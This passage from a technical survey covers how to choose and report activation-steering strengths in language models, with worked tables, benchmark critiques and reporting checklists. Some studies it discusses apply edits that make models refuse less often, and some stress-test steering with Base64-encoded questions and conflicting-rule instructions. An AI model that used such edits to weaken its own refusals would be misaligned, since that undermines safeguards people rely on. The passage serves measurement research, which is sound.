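Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer edit at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but only 48% of the way through the larger one. Single-layer edits to the smaller model scored worse at layer 20 than at layer 10 on AXBENCH, so SteerScope may underrate them. The all-layer edit doesn't depend on the choice of layer, but it still didn't dominate prompting.

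The all-layer edit's advantage over prompting in combined score seems to depend on having enough training examples. With 24 examples per concept, the edit raised the larger model's combined score by 0.91, compared with 1.06 for prompting. In the language tests, which used all 144 examples per concept, the edit's gain in English was 1.18, compared with 1.03 for prompting. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different sampling settings.

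Prompting can also be adjusted, even when a plot shows it as a single point. Yang and colleagues argue that activation edits remain useful because changing their strength gives access to stronger effects. Their main prompting method has another language model write a prompt for each concept, while a simpler one tells the model to include the concept even if the answer then makes no sense. In the English part of the language tests on the 9B model, the simpler prompt raised concept presence by 1.45 points, more than any edit at its chosen strength, and lowered relevance by 0.51. The main method raised concept presence by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.04. Changing the prompt therefore moved the model along a frontier, trading relevance for concept presence, so a fair comparison would sweep several prompts as well as several strengths.

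## Rules for choosing one strength

Choosing one point on a Pareto frontier takes a rule for trading effect against damage, and common rules disagree. These are the scores from the invented sweep in the previous section, with two kinds of average added:

| Strength | Concept presence | Relevance | Fluency | Plain mean | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 0 |
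| 2 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.47 | 1.27 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Six rules choose four different strengths:

| Rule | Strength chosen |
| --- | --- |
| Greatest effect | 8 |
| Greatest effect with at most a 5% loss of relevance and of fluency | 2 |
| Highest plain mean | 4 |
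| Highest harmonic mean | 6 |
| Bend, or "knee", of the frontier | 4 |
| Weakest edit with a concept score of at least 1.0 | 6 |

Each rule contains a judgement about how much damage the effect is worth, though some rules make it hard to see.

### Limits and requirements

Maximising the effect alone ignores damage, so the drop in fluency to 0.7 out of 2 at strength 8 has no influence on the choice.

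A damage limit excludes strengths that reduce relevance or fluency too much. With a 5% limit, both scores must be at least 1.9, so only strengths 0 and 2 qualify. A 10% limit also allows strength 4, and a 35% limit allows strength 6. The evaluator's judgement is mostly in choosing the limit, but the rule also ignores all damage below the limit and treats all damage above it as unacceptable. The 5% limit therefore excludes strength 4, even though moving from strength 2 to 4 would raise the concept score from 0.3 to 0.8 and lower relevance by only 0.1 and fluency by 0.2.

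At each token, *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) uses the largest strength from a fixed list that keeps the KL divergence from the unedited prediction below a threshold. This rule assumes that a stronger edit is better, so it needs no measure of the effect. But wanted changes also increase the KL divergence, so the rule weakens the edit most where the edit would change the prediction most, which may be where the concept should appear.

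The reverse approach is to set a required effect and use the weakest edit that reaches it. A required concept score of 0.5 gives strength 4, a score of 1.0 gives strength 6, and a score of 1.4 gives strength 8. The evaluator places no value on effect beyond the requirement and accepts whatever damage the chosen edit causes.

*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) steers an image model toward images with a high reward, where the reward measures how well an image fits its prompt. For each prompt, it chooses the smallest strength at which the average reward reaches a target, so prompts that the model already handles well get little or no steering. Of all the ways to reach the target, this one stays closest to the unedited model in KL divergence.

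That guarantee depends on the edit reweighting whole images by their reward. The simplified language model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues has the same property, because steering it reweights each token by e^(αM(z)), where M takes the place of the reward. In a real transformer, the later layers also change the result, so the weakest sufficient edit along one steering vector may do more damage than an edit along another.

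For a probe-guided edit in a classifier, the rule would choose the smallest λ at which the probe's output reaches a required value. In the earlier invented example, a required probability of 0.7 gives λ = 0.8. The evaluator would still have to check the classifier's prediction, since the edit can change the probe's output without changing the prediction.

When an evaluator sets both a requirement and a limit, the two rules choose opposite ends of the useful range. If the concept score must be at least 0.5 and the loss at most 35%, the range runs from strength 4 to strength 6. Strength 4 leaves a larger margin if the edit does more damage than expected, and strength 6 leaves a larger margin if its effect is weaker than expected.

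### Weighted sums and knees

A weighted sum sets an exchange rate between effect and damage:

score = effect − w × damage

Let damage be the fall in the lower of the relevance and fluency scores. For strengths 0 to 8, it is then 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.3. The weight w determines the choice:

| Weight w | Strength chosen |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.33 | 8 |
| 0.33 to 1 | 6 |
| 1 to 4 | 4 |
| Above 4 | 0 |

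Strength 2 is on the frontier, but no weight makes it the best choice. On a plot of effect against damage, it lies below the straight line between strengths 0 and 4, and a point below that line never has the best weighted sum of effect and damage. An evaluator who raised w to get a gentler edit would go straight from strength 4 to no edit.

The plain mean of the three scores is a weighted sum with equal weights. It can be highest with no edit, because the unedited model starts with full marks on relevance and fluency. In the invented sweep, strength 0 ties with strength 6. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the best strength in the sweep scored about 0.75 for concept, 1.5 for relevance and 1.0 for fluency, a mean of 1.08. An unedited model that never mentions the tower gets about 1.33, so choosing the highest mean would have meant making no edit. Adding more damage measures to the mean makes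 that outcome more likely, since the unedited model does well on each.

The knee is the point beyond which further gains in effect come with much more damage. One way to find it is to draw a straight line between the two ends of the frontier and take the point farthest above it, which is strength 4 here. This method implicitly sets a weight, because the farthest point is also the one with the highest weighted sum when w equals the slope of the line, which is 1.5/1.3, or about 1.15. The ends of the sweep therefore determine w. If the evaluator forgot to remove strength 10 and drew the line to that point, w would fall to 0.47 and the knee would move to strength 6.

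### The harmonic mean and the order of averaging

Wu and colleagues choose the strength for each concept in AXBENCH by the harmonic mean of the concept, relevance and fluency scores:

H = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

If any score is zero, H is zero. This rules out both an unedited model that never shows the concept and an edit that reduces the text to gibberish.

The harmonic mean also trades one score against another, but the rate changes along the curve. A small gain in one score counts in proportion to 1 divided by the square of that score. At strength 2, a gain in concept presence counts about 40 times as much as an equal gain in relevance. At strength 8, a gain in fluency counts about 4.6 times as much as an equal gain in concept presence. The rule therefore favours balanced scores, which is why it chooses strength 6, where all three are between 1.3 and 1.4. That may suit a benchmark, but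 a company whose chatbot needs fluent text would probably prefer strength 4.

The result also depends on whether the evaluator averages the scores first or computes H for each answer first. In this invented breakdown of ten answers at each strength, the average scores match the sweep exactly:

| Strength | Number of answers | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | H of each answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
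| 4 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The harmonic mean (H) of the average scores is 1.27 at strength 4 and 1.33 at strength 6, so this method selects strength 6. Computing H for each of the ten answers and then averaging gives 1.20 at strength 4 and 1.02 at strength 6, which changes the choice to strength 4. The three garbled answers at strength 6 are unusable but still raise the average concept score, whereas they add nothing to the average of the H values. The average of the H values never exceeds the H of the averages, and the gap grows when good scores on different measures come from different answers.

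In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the edited model's average scores of 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78 have a harmonic mean of 1.00. The reported figure is 0.44 because it averages the harmonic means of the individual answers. An answer with no zeros has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so at least 56% of the answers must have scored zero on one or more of the three measures, which can't be inferred from the three averages.

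Classification research has the same ambiguity. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class that is flagged). Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use for averaging F1 over classes. The two formulas can give scores that differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they can rank classifiers differently.

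### Excluding degenerate strengths first

Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend choosing the strength in two steps. The evaluator first finds the largest strength before the model clearly degenerates and discards all higher strengths. Signs of degeneration include a few tokens taking nearly all the probability, or predictions that hardly depend on the prompt. From the remaining strengths, the evaluator then chooses the one that maximises concept presence within a set limit on quality loss, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

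The first step takes little compute because it needs only next-token probabilities on a few unrelated prompts, without long answers or a judge model. The evaluator should compare these probabilities with the unedited model's, since a single token can rightly get most of the probability when the next word is obvious.

If the damage measure is reliable, the first step saves computing time but doesn't change the choice, because degenerate strengths would exceed the damage budget anyway. The step matters more when the measure can improve as text gets worse. For example, an evaluator who limited only perplexity could accept an edit that makes the model repeat itself, because repetitive text can have low perplexity.

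The second step is to choose the strength with the greatest effect within a damage limit, so where to set that limit is still a judgement. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say that their theory narrows the search for a strength but doesn't replace it.

### Choosing and scoring on separate data

When the same answers are used to choose a strength and to report its score, the winning strength looks better than it is, because part of its lead is luck that won't repeat on new prompts.

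Suppose 14 strengths are equally good, and scores vary between answers with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 10 answers per strength, each average has a standard error of 0.16. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 14 averages will be about 0.27 above the true value. The difference-in-means method scored between 0.16 and 0.32 on AXBENCH, so a bias of this size could double a method's score. The bias is smaller when some strengths are clearly worse than others, or when all of them are tested on the same easy and hard prompts.

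Wu and colleagues avoid this bias by using five of the 10 instructions for each concept to choose among 14 strengths and reporting the score on the other five. The reported score is then an unbiased measure of the whole procedure, but the choice of strength is noisy because it relies on only five answers per strength. The same edits might have scored higher with more instructions for choosing the strength.

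Yang and colleagues choose the strength on the full evaluation set and acknowledge that this may introduce "some optimism". The bias is probably small, because they choose one strength per method across all concepts. With 5,000 independent answers per strength, the bias in the example would fall to about 0.01. Answers about the same concept are not independent, so the real figure would be somewhat higher.

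### FaithSteer-BENCH

A strength chosen on separate data can still fail when prompts change. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by choosing one strength per method and model, then keeping it fixed through tests of control, capability and robustness.

One method chooses a strength using eight sets of multiple-choice questions on behaviours such as refusal, hallucination and survival instinct. It measures control as the average probability that the model gives to the target answer. The method sets aside part of each dataset for calibration and computes control on each of these parts at every candidate strength. For each strength, it takes a fixed quantile of the results, then chooses the strength with the highest value.

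When strengths nearly tie, Ding and colleagues prefer one on a stable plateau to an isolated peak. Suppose control is 0.55, 0.72, 0.58, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.70 at strengths 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. Strength 4 has the highest value, but its neighbours are much lower, so its lead may be noise. Ding and colleagues would choose strength 10, in the middle of the plateau from 8 to 12. Control is more dependable there, but the stronger edit may also do more damage, which isn't part of the rule.

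The main rule chooses the strength that gives the most control, and capability is tested only afterwards. An appendix describes the search as balancing strength and coherence, but the formal rule has no term for coherence. The published strengths don't seem to follow the formal rule strictly. For vectors from principal component analysis on Llama 2 7B Chat, the chosen strength was 20. On the test data, that strength gave less control than no edit on seven of the eight datasets and would have scored below no edit at every quantile. The candidates included 0, so the rule could have chosen no edit. Either the calibration data were misleading or another criterion affected the choice.

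The edit then has to pass three tests, with thresholds that are the same for every method:

- **Control:** the target answer has an average probability of at least 0.70, which is at least 0.15 above the unedited model's. Accuracy rises by at least 0.05, and the variance between questions is at most 0.020.
- **Capability:** average accuracy on four general benchmarks falls by no more than 2 percentage points.
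- **Robustness:** under every stress condition, the edit keeps at least 80% of its original control.

Ding and colleagues set these thresholds by inspecting results on separate development data and choosing conservative values. They ran the full set of stress conditions on the refusal questions, with two kinds of steering vector:

| Model and vector | Control | Gain in control | Capability change, points | Lowest share of control kept | Tests passed |
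| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, difference of means | 0.77 | 0.12 | +1.5 | 66% | Capability |
| Llama 2 7B, probe | 0.77 | 0.12 | −11.3 | 66% | None |
| Llama 2 13B, difference of means | 0.75 | 0.08 | −0.5 | 64% | Capability |
| Llama 2 13B, probe | 0.75 | 0.08 | −6.0 | 65% | None |
| Qwen2.5-7B, difference of means | 0.66 | 0.04 | −1.8 | 76% | Capability |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probe | 0.65 | 0.03 | −7.3 | 75% | None |
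| Gemma 7B, difference of means | 0.58 | 0.16 | +0.3 | 83% | Capability, robustness |
| Gemma 7B, probe | 0.64 | 0.22 | −5.3 | 72% | None |

No edit passed the control test. The unedited Llama 2 7B had a control score of 0.65 on these questions, so an edit had to reach 0.80 to show the required gain. The accuracies on this dataset are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests it has about 50 questions. With that few questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 0.75 is about 6 points, which is more than the required gain of 5 points.

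All four probe vectors failed the capability test, but a weaker edit might have passed. Maximising control only among strengths within the capability limit would have meant searching for one. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a single strength doesn't show the full trade-off, and Yang and colleagues criticise the benchmark for the same reason.

The stress results vary greatly between conditions:

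| Stress condition | Share of control kept, across the eight edits |
| --- | --- |
| Vector built from 10% of the examples | 98% to 104% |
| Prompt that gives the model a role | 92% to 117% |
| Instruction to follow a conflicting rule | 77% to 103% |
| Answers labelled 1 and 2 instead of A and B | 92% to 105% |
| Question translated into Chinese | 85% to 103% |
| Question encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits | 64% to 83% |

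Base64 gave the lowest result for every edit, tied with the conflicting rule in one case. Without Base64, seven of the eight edits would have passed the robustness test. Control under Base64 was between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two answers would give. The models may have been unable to read the questions. The stress results don't include the unedited models, so they can't separate this explanation from a failure of steering.

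The only pass on robustness is also weak evidence. Under Base64, control for the difference of means fell from 0.58 to 0.48 on Gemma, which kept 83% of its original control, and from 0.77 to 0.51 on Llama 2 7B, which kept only 66%. Gemma passed because it had less control to lose. Measuring only the control above chance would remove this advantage.

### Strengths that adapt to each input

A fixed strength is a compromise between inputs that need different strengths. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the context. In the letter example, the probability of "b" peaks near α = 0.9 after an uppercase context. After a lowercase context, it peaks just below α = 0, so even a weak positive edit lowers it. They conclude that the strength should adapt to the prompt, but leave the exact rule to future work.

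In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose one such rule. They argue that later layers pull activations towards stable regions, called basins, and that English and Chinese text occupy different ones. To find the basins around an activation, they rotate it towards Chinese and measure how quickly the output of the next few layers changes. They choose the strength at which this output changes most slowly within the neighbouring basin, up to a maximum. If the activation already seems to be in the Chinese basin, they don't edit it.

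They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. They had tuned the best fixed strength on another 1,000 Wikipedia tokens. The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese and how often it clearly belonged to another script. The rest were neutral tokens, such as punctuation.

| Strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, web |
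| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Best fixed strength | 68.1% | 74.8% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 77.9% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Tuning the fixed strength gave most of the improvement. Adapting it added 1.0 percentage point of Chinese tokens on Wikipedia and 3.1 on web text, which closed 9% and 41% of the gap to the last row. That row is an upper bound rather than a usable rule, because Finlayson and colleagues chose each strength after seeing its result. The experiment didn't measure damage, so a Chinese token counted as a success even if it made no sense in the sentence.

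*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives better evidence on the trade-off because it compares edits with equal side effects. The study steered three models towards answering "unknown" to factual questions. One version used a probe to decide which questions to steer, while the other applied the same edit to every question, at a strength that had equal side effects on a reference group of questions. On questions that the models had answered wrongly and with low confidence, the probe version increased "unknown" answers by 29 percentage points in Llama, 25 in Qwen and 17 in Gemma, compared with 25, 12 and 15 for the uniform edit. The probe separated uncertain from confident errors no better than the entropy of the model's first token, a simple measure of its uncertainty, so a simpler rule might work as well.

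Such a rule is often called a gate. *Dr. No* (2026) uses one when steering vision-language models to decline questions they can't answer, because a uniform edit can also make them refuse questions they could have answered correctly. The gate combines the activations of a few SAE features linked to declining. When those activations are weak, the edit shrinks to a chosen minimum, which can be zero. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) trains a gate at every layer to set the strength from the current activation, which replaces manual sweeps over layers and strengths.

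Most adaptive rules still have a setting that the evaluator has to choose. Image steering needs a target reward, the KL rule needs a limit, and *Dr. No* needs a minimum strength. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) scales its edit with each activation, because adding a constant vector doesn't account for differences between inputs, but it also multiplies every edit by a global α. These settings change both the edit's effect and the damage it does, so the evaluator has to choose them on one set of prompts and test them on another, as with a fixed strength.

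## What a report of a strength sweep should contain

A strength chosen in one setting can be too weak or too strong in another, and readers can't detect this from a result at one strength. In July 2026, Pinto measured edits in ordinary chat and in agent tasks, using one strength per comparison. The ratio of the effect in agent tasks to the effect in chat ranged from 0.43 to 2.00, and Pinto treated these ratios as fixed properties of the models. A later version of the study replaces that result with a sweep of strengths in both settings, which shows that the ratio depends on the strength used.

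### A result at one strength can mislead

The new version covers six models and two edits, one that makes a model refuse more often and one that makes it refuse less often. Some models got only one of the edits, so there are seven model-edit pairs to compare, plus one that failed outright. Each comparison uses the same 200 task instructions, steering vector and layer in two settings. In the chat setting, the model answers directly. In the agent setting, a longer prompt tells the model to reason in steps and call tools, which return fixed dummy results.

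These are the six comparisons that passed Pinto's validity checks. Pinto computed the effect ratio, meaning the agent effect divided by the chat effect, for five of them:

| Model and edit | EC50 in chat | EC50 in agent tasks | Range of the effect ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, more refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| OLMo 2 7B, less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.59 to 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.91 to 2.01 |
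| Qwen2.5-7B, less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.87 to 2.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.84 to 10.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B, more refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | Not computed |

In all five, the ratio is below 1 at some strengths and above 1 at others. An invented example shows how this can happen. Both curves run from 0% to 100%, but the chat curve has an EC50 of 10 and a slope of 3, and the agent curve has an EC50 of 12 and a slope of 6:

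| Strength | Effect in chat | Effect in agent tasks | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 11% | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 89% | 96% | 1.07 |
| 40 | 98% | 99.9% | 1.01 |

At a strength of 10, the edit seems half as effective in agent tasks as in chat, but at 20 it seems slightly more effective than in chat. Near the ceiling, the ratio is close to 1 whichever way the curve has moved, so it doesn't indicate the direction of the shift. In Pinto's data, the ratio was 1.00 for Llama at a strength of 9 and 1.04 for the "more refusal" edit to Qwen2.5-7B at 53, with overlapping intervals, even though the EC50 rose in Llama and fell in Qwen.

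The shifts are large enough to matter in use. Someone who tuned the "less refusal" edit to Qwen2.5-7B in chat might choose a strength of 17, almost three times the EC50 in agent tasks. Expressing strength relative to activation length would not correct this. Activations were 9% to 14% shorter in the agent setting in all five comparisons where Pinto measured them, which should lower every EC50 by a similar percentage. But Llama's EC50 rose by 21%, and the EC50 of this edit in Qwen fell by 64%.

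The comparison that Pinto excluded, the "more refusal" edit to OLMo 2 7B, is the earlier example of a curve fitted past the strength at which the text collapsed. The fit gave a shift in EC50 of +20.4 from chat to agent tasks, but the measured points cross the halfway level 3.6 units earlier in agent tasks than in chat, so the fitted shift was in the wrong direction for those points. At a strength of 43, no chat answers and only two agent answers were coherent. The fitting code could not compute an uncertainty for the point based on two answers, so it used the smallest allowed value and gave that point the most weight.

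Pinto is an independent researcher working alone, and an automated AI system designed, ran and scored much of the work. Coherent answers were scarce at some strengths. In one of the included comparisons, one strength had only eight questions with coherent answers in both settings. The sizes of the shifts vary by up to a factor of three depending on the fitted formula, but their directions do not change. The evidence for an upward shift comes from Llama alone, and the interval for that shift included zero when Pinto left out the strengths above a validity limit. The evidence against the ratio is stronger, because the ratio still crossed 1 in all four comparisons that remained after excluding Llama.

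The chat prompt also contained an instruction that encouraged compliance, which the agent prompt lacked, so the two settings differed in more than the agent format. The study therefore shows that a strength may not transfer between two prompts, but it doesn't show which difference between them moved the curve.

### Strength, layer and the grid

A report should give every strength both as a raw multiplier and relative to the model's typical activation length. Readers need the raw value to repeat the edit and the relative value to compare it with others. In Pinto's six comparisons, the largest chat EC50 was 479 times the smallest in raw units. Dividing by each model's typical activation length reduced that ratio to 22, or to 2.7 without Gemma. Gupta and Gupta found that the strengths they used on Qwen models were 75% to 190% of the activation length in a Llama model and severely damaged its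 text.

A report should state the layer and the edited token positions along with the strength, because changing either one changes the dose. For a probe-guided edit, it should give λ and the spread of relative strengths over the test inputs.

The report should also include every strength tested, including zero and those that failed. Pinto fits a curve only if the grid has at least five strengths, the highest is at least four times the lowest, and the midpoint lies between them. The grids in both settings must meet these conditions. Only one of the 25 pairs of grids in the data behind the July version did, so Pinto had to run new sweeps instead of refitting the old results.

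The rule is a minimum, and a grid can meet it without locating the midpoint well. For the "less refusal" edit to Llama 3.1 8B, the July data covered strengths of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 32 in chat. The response was 0.72 at 4 and zero at the other four strengths. The whole transition therefore happened between 4 and 8, and the strengths of 12, 16 and 32 did not help locate it. An evaluator who wants to report an EC50 should add at least two strengths inside the steep part of the curve.

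### Effect and damage at every strength

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of how networks store and use features, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a score at one strength doesn't resolve the trade-off. They want researchers to measure the target behaviour, general capability and the behaviours that should stay the same over a range of strengths. With these curves, a hospital and a games company could apply different damage limits to the same published sweep. If the authors publish results only at the strength they chose, both have to accept the authors' limit or repeat the experiment.

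A report should give the share of coherent outputs alongside the effect at each strength, particularly if it computes the effect from coherent answers only. In the excluded OLMo comparison, Pinto computed the near-perfect response of 0.995 at a strength of 30 this way, and only 23% of the answers were coherent. Coherent refusals therefore made up at most about 23% of all answers.

For the same reason, Gupta and Gupta recommend using their fixed set of questions as standard practice and reporting the share of unclear answers separately. In one of their tests, 41% of answers were unclear under the edit and 27% under a random direction of equal length. Scoring only the clear answers would have compared the edit and the random direction on different questions.

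A report should list each damage measure separately alongside any average, since an average over many abilities can hide the loss of one. It should also give the sample size for each measure. Yang and colleagues ran four resource-intensive benchmarks on only 50 concepts and the others on 500. If results vary equally between concepts in both groups, the four benchmarks have standard errors about three times as large, yet all the measures count equally in the combined damage score.

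A report needs to give the sample size and interval for each strength, because the number of usable answers can fall as strength rises. Testing many strengths also produces some apparent effects by chance. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which includes a steering experiment on an OLMo model, tested six strengths with 100 matched random seeds in each of four conditions, for 2,400 outputs. At a strength of 4, the 95% intervals for both steering directions excluded zero, but neither effect was significant after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.055). A reader who saw only the intervals would have concluded that the effect started at a lower strength than the study's own criterion supports.

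### Random directions as a control

Steering with random directions of the same length as the steering vector shows how much an outcome changes just because the edit disturbs the activations. For a probe-guided edit, each input's random direction should be as long as the edit that input received.

One random direction is a weak control because it can have an effect of its own. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* steered the model up and down on an outcome called SOCIAL. The one random direction in the experiment lowered that outcome by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 7.8 at 32. Combining these figures with the published comparisons gives:

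| Strength and edit | Change from the unedited model | Difference from the random direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16, up | +17.1 | +23.7 |
| 16, down | −24.4 | −17.8 |
| 32, up | +26.1 | +33.9 |
| 32, down | −32.7 | −24.9 |

The downward edit looks stronger than the upward edit when both are compared with the unedited model, but weaker when they are compared with the random direction. Both edits clearly have a larger effect than this random direction, but a different random direction could change the ranking again.

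If the steering vector were no better than a random direction, it would still have a larger effect than all K random directions with probability 1/(K + 1). That is 50% with one random direction, 17% with five and 5% with 19. Five directions can show roughly how much random effects vary, but beating all five is not strong evidence by itself. Gupta and Gupta saw similar variation when they removed random sets of eight attention heads instead of adding random directions. Over 100 sets, the average effect was 0.141 with a standard deviation of 0.108, and they concluded that one random comparison was insufficient.

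The report should give the spread over random directions as well as their average. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random directions with published seeds and kept each one fixed across prompts and answer formats. The steering vector's standardised effect relative to these directions ranged from 4.84 to 5.06 in the original answer format, so the choice of random direction barely mattered. In a reversed format, the effect ranged from −0.17 to 0.18, and the vector had no clear advantage over the random directions. A random control therefore can't replace a test with different answer formats.

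Directions of equal length may also disturb the model by different amounts. In Gupta and Gupta's sweep, a random direction would need α of about 27 to produce as much KL as the steering vector did at α = 20. Matching the directions by KL would not change their conclusion, since random directions had almost no effect on the model's use of the document at any strength. *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of how to audit steering claims, recommends matching directions by KL or a similar measure of their effect on predictions.

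Another control builds the vector the same way but with shuffled labels. Yang and colleagues split the training examples into two random groups and subtracted one group's average from the other's. The resulting vector keeps general properties of the activations that a purely random direction lacks, but it can also keep some of the concept. *SteerCheck* found that a shuffled direction can retain much of the real one after rescaling.

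Suppose a vector comes from 100 pairs of examples, and shuffling reverses 45 of them. The other 55 still point the right way, so 10% of the concept's contribution remains. If the unrelated part of each pair's difference is random and equal in length to the concept part, averaging shrinks it to about 10% as well. The shuffled vector is then short, but it lies at only about 45° to the real one. Stretching it to full length restores much of the concept, so using it as a control makes the real vector look less specific than it is. Using more pairs does not help, because both parts shrink at the same rate. The report should therefore state the angle between each shuffled vector and the real one. *SteerCheck* tested this on one behaviour, agreeing with users at the expense of truth, and at one layer per model.

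### Baselines and the selection rule

A report should include results for the unedited model, to show how much of the outcome was there before the edit, and for a prompted model, to show whether the edit was worth making. On 137 questions, Gupta and Gupta's unedited model followed the document 46.7% of the time, and their edit at α = 20 raised this to 56.9%. A rewritten prompt, which presented the document as something Bob had said and asked for Bob's opinion, reached 55.5%, and fine-tuning on preferred answers reached 75.9%. Without the last two results, a reader could not tell that the edit did about as well as rewording the question and worse than fine-tuning.

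The report should state the rule used to choose the highlighted strength, any damage limit in that rule, and whether the data used to choose the strength also produced the final score. These details matter most when authors choose a separate strength for each comparison. Pinto cites a study by Agarwal (2026) on moving steering vectors between models, in which one method succeeded in 71% of cases at the best strength for each pair of models. At a fixed strength, the same method's average effect was −0.004. Choosing the best of several noisy results can produce part of such a gap, so the first figure is hard to interpret without the second.

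### What three studies published

Pinto, Yang and colleagues, and Gupta and Gupta each published a large part of this list, but left out different things:

| Item | Pinto | Yang and colleagues | Gupta and Gupta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units of strength | Raw, with EC50s also relative to activation length | Each method's own factor | Raw, with average activation lengths |
| Layer | One per model | Layer 20 for single-layer edits | Layer 21 of 28 in the main sweep |
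| Range of the main curves | All strengths, including collapsed text | Up to the peak concept score | All strengths |
| Damage along the sweep | Share of coherent answers | Eleven measures and their average | KL and recall without the document |
| Random control | At least five directions per edit | Vector from shuffled labels | Directions of equal length |
| Prompted baseline | None | Two | One |
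| Chosen strength | None | Highest combined score | Strongest edit within the damage limits |

Pinto omits some of these items partly because a study of how curves move between settings doesn't need to recommend a strength. Gupta and Gupta come closest to reporting the full list for one edit, but they report MMLU and ARC only at α = 20. Readers can see how KL changes at higher strengths, but not whether benchmark accuracy would have stayed acceptable. Readers can also calculate that α = 20 is a relative strength of about 0.19, because the direction has length one and the average Qwen activation has length 103.7.

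Yang and colleagues measure the most kinds of damage, but their main plots end each method's curve at its highest concept score. This is reasonable for comparing frontiers, but it doesn't show how quickly a method fails beyond the peak. Two methods could have identical curves up to that point, but at the next strength one might lose a little of the concept while the other produces gibberish. A user would prefer the first, since prompts and settings change in use. The complete sweeps are in an appendix. The main plots also omit methods whose concept score never reaches 0.2 out of 2.

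### The lack of an agreed standard

Strength sweeps seem to have no agreed reporting standard. Benchmarks such as SteerScope specify a set of tests, but an evaluator who needs other tests has no common list of what to publish.

The nearest thing to a standard for these reports is a checklist in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026). It includes checking that accuracy does not collapse on tasks the model could already do, and reporting side effects both with the edit applied only where it is needed and with it applied everywhere. It also includes reporting the distribution of answer labels before and after the edit, and the cosine between the steering vector and the output directions of those labels. These checks can expose an edit that seems to improve reasoning but really pushes the model towards answering "A". They would be useful additions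 to a sweep, but the checklist doesn't specify which strengths to test or report.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting, and is meant to give outsiders enough information to judge an evaluation's quality. A similar standard for concept edits could be much shorter, because most of the necessary information fits in one table with a row for each strength.

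### Whether the full list costs too much

Many items on the list take little extra work to report. An evaluator who has run a sweep already knows the layer, the strengths, the number of answers and how many were coherent. Calculating relative strength requires only the lengths of activations that the model already computes. Publishing the score of every answer would also let others apply their own damage limits. To avoid releasing potentially harmful text, Pinto removed the generated answers but published their scores, which were enough to refit the main results.

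Random directions and extra damage tests are the expensive items. Suppose an evaluator uses 200 prompts and eight strengths above zero, with five random directions at every strength and one unedited and one prompted run. This takes

200 × (8 + 8 × 5 + 2) = 10,000 answers

and random directions account for 8,000 of them. Testing random directions only at the chosen strength and the highest strength reduces the total to 4,000. The evaluator can no longer see exactly where random disturbance starts to matter, but still has a control at the strength that people will use. For small models, even the larger number may be affordable. Pinto planned a further experiment in the agent setting and priced its text generation at about $205.

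A coarse first sweep saves more compute, but the report should include its results. Pinto used a short chat-only test to locate the steep part of the curve before starting longer agent runs. The shift in the curve between chat and agent tasks limits this shortcut. For the "less refusal" edit to Qwen2.5-7B, a grid centred on the chat EC50 of 17 and spanning a factor of four would run from 8.5 to 34 and miss the agent-task EC50 of 6.2. The first agent runs therefore need a wider range than the chat results suggest.

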